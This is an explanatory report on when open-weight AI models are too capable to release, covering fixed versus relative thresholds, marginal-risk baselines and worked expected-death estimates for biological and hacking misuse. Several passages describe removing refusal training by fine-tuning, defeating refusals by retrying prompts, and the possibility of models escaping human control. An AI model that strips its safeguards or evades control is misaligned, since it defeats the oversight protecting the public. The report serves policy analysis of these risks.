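# How Capable an Unrestricted AI Model Can Be Before Its Release Is Too Dangerous

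## What unrestricted models are and why their distance from restricted ones matters

An unrestricted AI model is one that people can use without its developer's safeguards or monitoring, and that the developer cannot withdraw. Most are open-weight models, meaning that the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. The most capable models are usually restricted. Their developers keep the parameters private and let people use the models only through a service the developer controls, sometimes only after vetting them.

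For most models this difference concerns customers and researchers more than the public. It becomes a question of public safety once a model is good at something like breaking into computer networks or helping to make a dangerous virus. At some level of ability, publishing the parameters would be too dangerous, and nobody has settled where that level lies. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote that no one had yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes such models. In December another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, issued its own release conditions. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which depend on how a model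 compares with existing open-weight and frontier models. The main dispute in this area is whether the dangerous level is fixed or moves as other models improve, and DeepSeek's tiers imply that it moves.

### What a download contains and what it leaves behind

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), but anyone who has the finished weights can skip that expense, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its explainer on open models. They can run the model on private computers or a rented cloud account, and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training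 data and code, so "open-weight" is more accurate than the common term "open source".

On a hosted service, a request passes through several checks. The company knows which account sent it. A classifier, a smaller program that screens text, can block the request before it reaches the model. The model may refuse the request if its developer trained it to, and another classifier can block a harmful answer before the user sees it. Staff monitoring traffic can spot a pattern of abuse and ban the user. If someone finds a way around the checks, the company can fix them for every user at once or, in the worst case, withdraw the model.

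Almost none of these safeguards are in the model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes what is lost when a developer releases the weights. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which the developer permanently gives up. Refusal training remains in the weights, but it is weak. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and Tse and colleagues add that an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but repeating the attempt a few times was enough to get past the refusals. Developers can also release filters with the weights. Anyone can switch these off, as AISI noted in earlier guidance,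 though they still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

One competent team can strip the safeguards from a large model and publish the result. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users, most of whom could not retrain the model themselves, then only have to download the stripped copy. Hardware is a greater obstacle than skill. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power to run and modify, which in their view concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. Whether the risk stays concentrated or spreads to ordinary users probably depends on how cheaply people can rent the computing power.

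One protection that survives release fairly well is leaving hazardous material out of the training data, because an attacker then has no hidden knowledge to uncover. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But a user can still give the model the missing information later, for example through a search tool, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering probably works better for specialised facts, such as those in virology, than for a general skill such as finding errors in code, which would be hard to remove without also removing the ability to program.

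### How a model becomes unrestricted

Open release is the usual route, and it is irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers. But anyone who has kept a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. The developer can't repair a flaw in the copies already out and can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. The copies also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts managing their misuse as a shared international interest.

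A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model's weights, but not a decision to publish them. This doesn't show that waiting is right, since delay has drawbacks too, but it leads some developers to release models in stages, starting with vetted researchers or security firms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. Stages allow time for testing, but once the final stage puts the weights online, the earlier limits on access no longer restrict anyone.

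Stealing a model's weights has the same result as releasing them and is just as irreversible. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A theft would be worse than a release in one respect, because the thief would probably take the most capable model available, which nobody would have filtered or tested on the assumption that strangers would hold its weights.

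People can also get unrestricted access to a model in two ways without obtaining its weights. Someone with a legitimate account, perhaps one that passed a vetting process, can illicitly resell access to people who would have failed it. Safeguards can also fail, when a user finds wording that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, or uses the company's own fine-tuning service to train away its refusals. If the company notices, it can revoke the account or repair the safeguard, but it can't take back what the user has already obtained. Both routes make a model unrestricted for some people for some time. They matter for setting a threshold mainly because they show how well restrictions work in practice, and so how much an open release would add.

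### Thresholds and the harms behind them

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a stated domain at which a developer or government commits to act differently, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping weights private. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Such policies typically set thresholds for a model's potential to help develop biological weapons, facilitate cyberattacks, replicate autonomously or automate AI research.

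A model's ability is only a proxy for the harm it could cause, which is what people care about. DeepSeek holds that risk also depends on a model's inclinations, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one, because an open release reaches every kind of user at once, and the most capable users can fine-tune the model into something more dangerous than what the developer released. They acknowledge that this argument assumes hosted safeguards work. Where a company's safeguards are poor, the two thresholds should be closer together.

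Catastrophic harm means harm on a scale that ordinary institutions cannot absorb or repair, such as an attack that kills large numbers of people or a long failure of power and water across a region. The term excludes fraud, harassment and most cybercrime. Unrestricted models make these serious harms easier too, but societies already have police, courts and insurance to deal with them. Any exact cut-off in deaths or money is a choice that whoever sets the threshold has to make openly.

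Systemic risk is a term from European regulation. The European Commission (2025) describes it as the risks from the most advanced models, and it covers severe harm across a society, from mass-casualty attacks to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues instead use the term for the effects of AI on labour markets and human autonomy. DeepSeek's policy concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical or biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the policy defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

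Researchers disagree about whether open release makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of the risks that open release amplifies because it lacks substantial evidence, while DeepSeek tests for it before publishing weights. DeepSeek's choice seems safer because, although the evidence is thin, a published model can't be recalled if the concern proves right.

### Two dates

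Most of the argument about unrestricted models assumes a simple sequence in which a restricted model becomes capable of something dangerous and an unrestricted model later does too. The time between the two is the lag. During the lag, the developer supervises use of the capability and can cut people off. Afterwards, anyone with the hardware can have it permanently.

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an account from inside the company, it was the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, so that they could find flaws before attackers had anything similar. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind, and published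 its weights after holding them back for two weeks of safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay at the time.

The danger after the later date depends on the capability, the length of the lag and what people do with it. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, defenders who have it early can find many of the flaws that attackers would find later, and attackers can't use a flaw that has been repaired everywhere. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. The head start, meaning the use that defenders make of the lag, is zero if no defender gets access to the restricted model, or if defenders find the flaws and nobody installs the repairs. The same few months would probably help less against biological weapons, because nobody can patch a human population the way an engineer patches a server.

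Tse and colleagues include this dependence in their account of a threshold. They consider a model too dangerous to release when the exposure its release creates outpaces what society can absorb at that moment, so a model too dangerous to publish in one year could be acceptable in a later one. This is the main argument for a relative threshold, which moves with the models and defences already in place. The argument for a fixed threshold, which depends only on the harm a capability would allow, starts from the same two dates. For some capabilities, no realistic lag between those dates may be long enough, and then it doesn't matter how far ahead the restricted models are.

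Real cases are more complicated. Whether a model has become capable is a judgement based on test results, and the answer differs between domains, which is why DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area of risk. A developer may have a capability in-house for some time before telling anyone, so defenders can be late to start preparing. If a restricted model is stolen, the lag ends on the day of the theft. There is no lag at all if an open-weight developer reaches a capability first, and Tse and colleagues reserve their most intensive testing and outside audits for releases that exceed the restricted frontier.

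Dating these events requires testing, and only a few organisations publish tests of both kinds of model. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, and in July 2026 it estimated the lag in that ability at four to seven months. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes evaluations of individual models, such as *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from 39 benchmarks into an index that places open-weight and closed models on one scale. The open-weight models in these comparisons come largely from China. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 with R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.

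Before DeepSeek releases a model, its testers take up three questions in turn, as 赵 reports: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the intended channel bring the risk down to an acceptable level. For deliberate misuse of published weights the question of inclination mostly falls away, since a user can retrain the model to be willing. The two dates add questions about the world outside the model. Someone who has to set a threshold, or to judge one that a company or government has set, needs answers to these, roughly in this order:

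1. Which harm is unacceptable, and what would a model have to be able to do to bring it about?
2. Which existing models and tools are the right comparison, given who can actually use them?
3. What can defenders do while only restricted models have the capability, and are they doing it?
4. What can the model do once capable people have removed its safeguards and worked to get the most out of it?
5. How long is the lag in this particular domain, and is it shrinking?
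6. What would withholding the model cost, and would it prevent the harm if another developer is about to publish something similar?
7. How far below the unacceptable level must the evidence place the model, and who decides when the evidence is unclear?

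## Turning an unacceptable harm into a fixed capability level

Setting a fixed capability threshold means working backwards from a harm. Someone names an outcome, decides how much risk of it they could tolerate, works out how a person with a capable model might cause it, and looks for the capability level at which the risk exceeds that limit. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to determine, and nobody has measured several of them.

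### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much, in terms of both likelihood and severity. For example, the chance of criminals using a model to do a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold specifies only an ability, such as helping a science graduate make a virus.

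Regulators in other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public's yearly chance of being killed by it is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

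Engineers can check an aircraft against a numerical risk threshold because parts fail often enough to count. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold, because testers can measure capabilities. A risk model connects the two thresholds by mapping the steps from a capability to a harm. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make the capability threshold too low, since there may be few attackers or defences may stop them.

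Starting from risk has two practical advantages. First, limits for hacking and biology can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, whereas a company that sets its capability levels separately may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Second, a company that has written down its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, once the model is finished, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, a company with a fixed limit still has a reason to produce low risk estimates.

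Any such limit must also specify what it applies to, as aviation's limit applies to each flight-hour. If each release is allowed 5,000 expected deaths a year, ten developers with one release each could together reach 50,000 without any of them exceeding the limit. A worldwide limit would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among developers, and no company can do that alone. This is one reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit.

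### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, that a successful attack kills a million people, and that without AI an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. Expected deaths, meaning the average over many possible years, are 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 1%, expected deaths rise to 100,000 a year, so the model adds 90,000.

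If the developer keeps the model on its own service, behind safeguards that stop 95% of the added harm, 4,500 added deaths remain. If the developer publishes the weights, all 90,000 remain. The general formula is:

added expected deaths = attempts × deaths per success × rise in the chance of success × share of the added harm that safeguards miss

For a limit of 5,000 added deaths a year, the formula gives a capability level for each model. The hosted model could raise the chance of success from 0.1% to as much as 1.1%, but an unrestricted model could raise it only to 0.15%. The tolerable rise is one-twentieth as large without the safeguards. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the death toll, because they are the same in both calculations and cancel out. Someone can therefore be very unsure of both numbers and still be confident that the tolerable capability is lower for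 an unrestricted model. The size of the difference depends on how well the safeguards work. If they stop only half of the added harm, the ratio falls from twenty to two.

Safeguards are easy to overrate because stopping 95% of the added harm is harder than refusing 95% of harmful requests. A determined attacker tries again after a refusal, and the people who get through may be the most skilled.

The absolute numbers are much less stable than the ratio. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

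| Change to the invented example | Added expected deaths a year, unrestricted | Added expected deaths a year, with safeguards that stop 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90,000 | 4,500 |
| One attempt a year instead of ten | 9,000 | 450 |
| A success kills 10,000 people | 900 | 45 |
| The model raises the chance of success only to 0.2% | 10,000 | 500 |
| The model raises the chance of success to 5% | 490,000 | 24,500 |
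| The model also doubles the number of attempts | 190,000 | 9,500 |

With a limit of 5,000 deaths, the unrestricted model fails in every row except the one where a success kills 10,000 people. The hosted model passes in four rows and fails in two. It would also fail on the original assumptions if its safeguards stopped 80% of the added harm instead of 95%, because 18,000 deaths would remain.

### Righetti's estimate for biological attacks

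Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made this kind of calculation, using real evidence where it was available. Like Koessler and colleagues' paper, the report comes from the research centre GovAI. It covers one scenario, in which up to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, build a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Because the scenario excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax, Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

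The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also manage it in practice, with materials to buy and police to avoid
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

AI changes the estimates in this model if it passes two tests, which together form a capability threshold. The first is a randomised trial, called an uplift trial, which AI passes if access to it increases the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates spend two weeks designing an attack with AI's help, and AI passes if a panel of national security judges gives their plans an average score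 of seven out of nine.

Righetti's main inputs, with and without such an AI system, are as follows.

| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
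| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

If an attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people, help from AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion. If AI could also help people identify new viruses with epidemic potential, expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year.

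Multiplying out the inputs shows that biologists with PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without AI, while science and engineering graduates account for more than 60% with it, because there are so many of them. Righetti also doubles the share of people without PhDs who would try, so part of the increase comes from willingness rather than skill. Without that doubling, the risk would be about 40% lower, and a test of the model cannot measure people's willingness to attempt mass murder.

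The risk a model adds also depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti estimates that, of those who would spend at least a month on such a project, about a third would still be working on it after three months and 8% after a year. A model therefore adds a lot of risk only if it helps people quickly.

Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths with AI is wide, running from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, reviewed the report and supplied their own inputs. Their median was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range from 550 to 250,000. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because they worked with Righetti's model and had read Righetti's figures. A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of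 safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The experts also expected the risk to rise substantially if models passed certain tests. But Righetti drew on that survey when choosing the inputs, so it isn't an independent check either.

The 14,000 is the median, or middle value, of Righetti's simulations, but a limit on expected deaths applies to the average. Multiplying the central chance of an epidemic by the central death toll gives about 26,000, and the average of the simulations is probably higher still, because the range extends much further up than down. Comparing the median with the limit therefore makes the model look safer than the calculation implies.

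The estimate assumes no further safeguards, so it applies more directly to an unrestricted model than to a hosted one. A company hosting the same model would subtract the harm its safeguards prevent. If they prevented 95% of it, as in the invented example, the 12,000 added deaths would fall to 600.

### The levels in company policies

The leading American companies already have fixed capability levels, though they set them with less calculation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for each area of risk, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole process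 of making a biological threat without human intervention. For hacking, High includes automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Anthropic's biological levels, as *AI and Biological Risk* describes them, are close to OpenAI's. A model reaches CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) when it can help people with an undergraduate science background create or obtain dangerous weapons, and CBRN-4 when it can substantially help experts develop new threats. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. This wording is closer to a risk threshold, but it includes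 no number. OpenAI does define severe harm in numbers, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say how likely such harm has to be before the risk is too high.

OpenAI wrote its levels for models with safeguards. A model at the High level in biology or hacking may be released to the public once measures against misuse are in place. OpenAI's examples are refusals that users cannot get around, monitoring that catches abusers, and access limited to trusted people, but an open release removes most of this protection.

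In August 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest on the company's scale. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused about two weeks of training and made a new form of monitoring mandatory, which required roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on September 1. Two days later the company released the model broadly, with stronger protections against harmful hacking (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone could have used the same hacking ability without the new monitoring.

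The levels are still useful for unrestricted models. A company that requires safeguards above a certain level implies that a model above that level would be too dangerous without them. By that reasoning, High is the natural ceiling for an open release, and Critical is well above it. Tse and colleagues' argument for a lower threshold for open-weight models suggests a ceiling somewhat below High, since outsiders will continue to fine-tune a published model. OpenAI asks its testers to fine-tune a model if its weights will be released, and it regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. But a company may set a level lower when crossing it only means adding safeguards, and OpenAI might have set High further up if crossing it had meant giving up the release. High is a reasonable starting point for a ceiling, but nobody derived it from a stated limit on harm.

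A company can also change a level in its own policy whenever it wants. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, Constantin reports, it was rewriting the framework because it had concluded that the document no longer suited the systems it was building. The new monitoring rules are stricter than before, so the company did not simply loosen the framework. But the rewrite began just as a model approached the top level, which is when a limit written in advance is meant to hold.

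### Why draw a fixed line when the inputs are guesses

The case for a fixed line rests mainly on two features of the harm. The first is that an open release is irreversible, which the annual figures above leave out. In the invented example, a developer who learns after six months that its hosted model is adding 90,000 expected deaths a year, perhaps because the safeguards have failed, can withdraw it and limit the total to 45,000. If the weights are public, the 90,000 expected deaths recur every year until defences improve, adding up to 450,000 over five years. Models should therefore be compared by total expected deaths over the time they stay dangerous, which widens the gap between hosted and unrestricted models beyond the factor of twenty.

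The other is that rare, very large disasters make up most of the average. Suppose that in the invented example nine successful attacks in ten kill 10,000 people each and the tenth kills ten million. The average is still about a million, but 99% of the expected deaths come from the largest attacks. Even with the model available, the chance that at least one of a year's ten attempts succeeds is just under 10%, and the chance of an attack that kills ten million is about 1%. Several years without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence that the release was safe. Regulators can deal with fraud by watching for harm and tightening the rules afterwards, but the first clear evidence of an epidemic risk may be the catastrophe itself, so they have to set the capability limit before any harm occurs.

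Critics can object that the inputs are guesses and that multiplying guesses makes the result look more precise than it is. They are right about the absolute numbers. The top of Righetti's interval is about 250 times the bottom, and the figure of 0.03 would-be attackers per million graduates rests on very few cases. No one can use such a model to show that a rise of 9 percentage points in a laboratory trial is acceptable and a rise of 10 isn't.

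How much the guesses matter depends on how many expected deaths a year society would tolerate from this source. Righetti's entire range with AI lies above a limit of 500 and below a limit of a million, so better data would not change the decision at either limit. The decision depends on the guesses only for limits in between, such as 10,000, where the calculation gives a band of capability in which reasonable people will disagree. A developer who publishes a model without doing the calculation has still assumed something about how many people would misuse it and how often they would succeed. Koessler and colleagues similarly want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them. They also point out that whoever sets the limit has to weigh the benefits of release, which a count of deaths omits.

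A fixed threshold doesn't depend on how capable other models are, but it can change as the world's defences change. If every company that sells DNA screened its orders well, fewer attacks would succeed, so a more capable model would stay within the same limit on deaths.

Unlike the other inputs, the chance of success without the model depends on a choice as well as on evidence, because someone has to decide which existing tools count. OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline for biology, which keeps the threshold fixed however many capable models other developers publish, whereas a baseline of today's tools would let it move. Suppose, in the invented example, that people can already download a model that raises the chance of success to 0.9%. A new model that raises it to 1% would bring the total to 100,000 expected deaths a year. It adds 10,000 of those deaths measured against today's tools, and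 90,000 measured against the old baseline.

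## Choosing what to compare the model with

Any estimate of the harm a model adds compares a world that has the model with a world that doesn't. The difference in harm between the two is the marginal risk, and the world without the model is the baseline.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Researchers can run the same test on two models and compare the results, but catastrophes are too rare for total risk to be estimated by counting them. Baselines already in use include human performance, the technology of an earlier year, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. For an open release, the three most important baselines are a world without AI, the best existing unrestricted model and the best restricted model.

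### One candidate, three answers

In the invented example, there are ten attempts a year, a million deaths per success and a 0.1% chance of success without AI. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that would raise that chance to 1%. The best model people can already download raises it to 0.97%, and the best restricted model would raise it to 5% if it had no safeguards.

| Baseline | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year with the candidate instead |
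|---|---|---|
| World without AI | 0.1% | 90,000 more |
| Best existing unrestricted model | 0.97% | 3,000 more |
| Best restricted model, ignoring its safeguards | 5% | 400,000 fewer |

The candidate's added deaths are eighteen times the earlier limit of 5,000 when the baseline is a world without AI, but within the limit when the baseline is the best downloadable model. Compared with the restricted model, the candidate just looks out of date. All three comparisons are correct, so a developer who picks the baseline after seeing the results can choose whether the model passes.

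Developers often leave unclear what they are comparing a model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that company policies are inconsistent about which one they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes the lack of a shared baseline, and contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, which judge risk against a stable one.

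The choice of comparison can also determine which dangers a company tests for. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists heightened marginal risk among the features that make a danger worth including in a safety policy. A company that counts today's downloadable models as existing tools could drop a danger from its policy because those models already pose it.

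### When a restricted model is a fair comparison

The figure of 400,000 fewer deaths is the least useful in the table because it is based on the assumption that attackers can use all of the restricted model's capabilities, which most attackers can't do if the safeguards work.

Suppose that the restricted model is the only other AI available, and that its safeguards stop 95% of attackers from getting any help from it. Those attackers still have a 0.1% chance of success, and publishing the candidate raises it to 1%. The release then adds 85,500 expected deaths a year, nearly as many as it would if there were no other AI. If the safeguards stop only half of the attackers, the release adds 45,000. If they stop nobody, it adds none, since every attacker can already use a better model. So the better a restricted model's safeguards work, the worse it is as a baseline for misuse.

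A developer who uses this baseline must show how often the safeguards fail. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask the same of people who oppose open release, warning them not to assume that a hosted model is safe, since users can get around its safeguards too. They also note that looking for flaws in software isn't necessarily misuse, so a company watching its traffic may struggle to tell attackers from defenders. Safeguards may therefore stop a smaller share of attackers in hacking than in areas where harmful requests are easier to recognise.

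Even a real safeguard failure may be a temporary baseline, since the company can repair it. Comparing the two models on release day means treating a failure that may last a week as permanent.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024, when researchers disagreed sharply about the dangers of open models. They thought that much of the disagreement arose because different studies had examined different parts of the problem. Their framework sets out what a complete analysis of one kind of misuse would contain:

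1. **The threat.** Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how?
2. **The existing risk.** How much of this harm is already possible without open models?
3. **The existing defences.** What already protects people, such as spam filters or laws?
4. **The evidence of marginal risk.** What does the open model add, given that risk and those defences?
5. **The ease of defending against the addition.** Could people adapt, perhaps by using the same models?
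6. **The uncertainties and assumptions.** What would have to stay true for the conclusion to hold?

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that only the study of child sexual abuse material completed them all. The studies of phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons all lacked the fourth step, evidence that open models add to the risk.

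In the biological study, Gopal and colleagues clearly identified the threat as untrained people obtaining and making pandemic viruses. But they didn't analyse how such a person might proceed without an AI model, or compare the model's help with information on the internet. They assumed that the safeguards of hosted models work, without considering that users might evade them. They also left out some important defences, such as controls on buying raw materials.

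Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people could now fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and non-experts could use the result. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well.

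The second judgement rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, that defenders would invest in using those tools, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anyone applying the 2024 judgement to a 2026 model should therefore check all three assumptions again, though the result doesn't show that the judgement was wrong when it was made.

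Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the framework. It covers only known kinds of risk, and it can't settle a release decision because it leaves out the benefits of a release and the drawbacks of refusing one. They also say that an incomplete study may still be correct, but doesn't show that open models add risk. Such a study doesn't show that they add no risk either, so someone still has to decide who must supply the missing evidence. Since a release is irreversible, it seems reasonable to ask the developer for that evidence beforehand.

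### How relative thresholds drift

The framework assesses one release at a time, but a series of releases can be dangerous even if each one passes. Suppose developers may publish any model that raises the risk by no more than 5% over the best existing unrestricted model. Each release then becomes the baseline for the next. After ten releases, the risk can reach 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its original level, and after fifteen it can more than double. If the series begins with the downloadable model in the table, expected deaths could rise from 97,000 a year to about 158,000 after ten releases.

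Developers could also exploit such a rule by reaching a large increase in risk through small steps, as *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes. A developer whose finished model would raise the risk by 60% couldn't publish it under the 5% rule, but could publish a series of intermediate versions first, each adding only a little risk. Increases from different developers also add up. In the post's example, ten companies that each add 1% in a month add about 10% between them.

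Small differences between models are also hard to detect. A difference of 5% is probably within the error of most tests of dangerous capabilities, so testers would report each new model as comparable to the last. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how every model could look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

A threshold tied to the best restricted model has a different weakness. Suppose a rule forbids releasing an unrestricted model only if it matches or exceeds the best restricted one. If unrestricted models always trail by a year, the rule never blocks a release, however dangerous both kinds become.

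Comparing unrestricted models with the best restricted model can become more reassuring as the danger grows. Suppose an attacker's chance of success with the best restricted model doubles every year, and unrestricted models stay one year behind. When the chance is 0.5% with the best unrestricted model and 1% with the restricted one, the gap is half a percentage point. Three years later the figures are 4% and 8%, and the gap is four points. Expected deaths with the unrestricted model have risen from 50,000 a year to 400,000, yet it appears to be further behind. Unrestricted models would reach the threshold only if the lag shortened. A threshold of this kind limits how quickly they catch up, which matters if defenders use the interval to prepare, but it doesn't limit how capable they become.

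### When the same capability is already public

Supporters of relative thresholds reply, with good reason, that if people can already download a model that helps them make a virus, withholding a second model with the same ability does little to hinder attackers. It also deprives legitimate users of a useful model.

For deliberate misuse this is often right, because the two models are substitutes. But Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that have to hold, and they doubt all of them:

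- Attackers must know that the existing model can help them. They may have heard only of a more famous one.
- They must be able to switch to it easily. A model that needs a room full of expensive hardware isn't a substitute for one that runs on a laptop.
- They must gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, since models with different strengths can do more in combination than either can alone.

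The reply is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, where each model is a separate source of danger. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. The LessWrong post compares this with risky research on viruses. If a laboratory with poor security has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, an equally careless laboratory nearby does not reduce the first one's risk.

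Even for misuse, the reply applies only to capabilities that are already public. It doesn't justify the extra 5%, or a developer's decision to be the first to publish a dangerous capability. That decision matters most, because every later developer can use it as an excuse to release the same capability.

Critics have proposed several fixes. One is to keep a running total. Developers would report each model's risk against a fixed-date baseline as well as against the latest models, and the increases would count towards a shared limit. If the limit were 25% above the starting level, four releases that each raised the risk by 5% would pass, bringing the total increase to about 22%, and a fifth would fail. The LessWrong post mentions a limit on how fast the risk may rise, which would also stop developers from splitting a large increase into small ones. Either limit would need someone to track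 the combined risk, since a developer can see its own contribution but has no authority over anyone else's.

Another solution is to combine the relative test with a fixed limit on capability. Below the limit, developers can decide whether to release a model by comparing it with existing ones. A model above the limit would be too dangerous to release even if it were only slightly more capable than the last. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for shared standards with clear thresholds of this sort. They object that OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, relied on a comparison with other models, which they call "a moving target".

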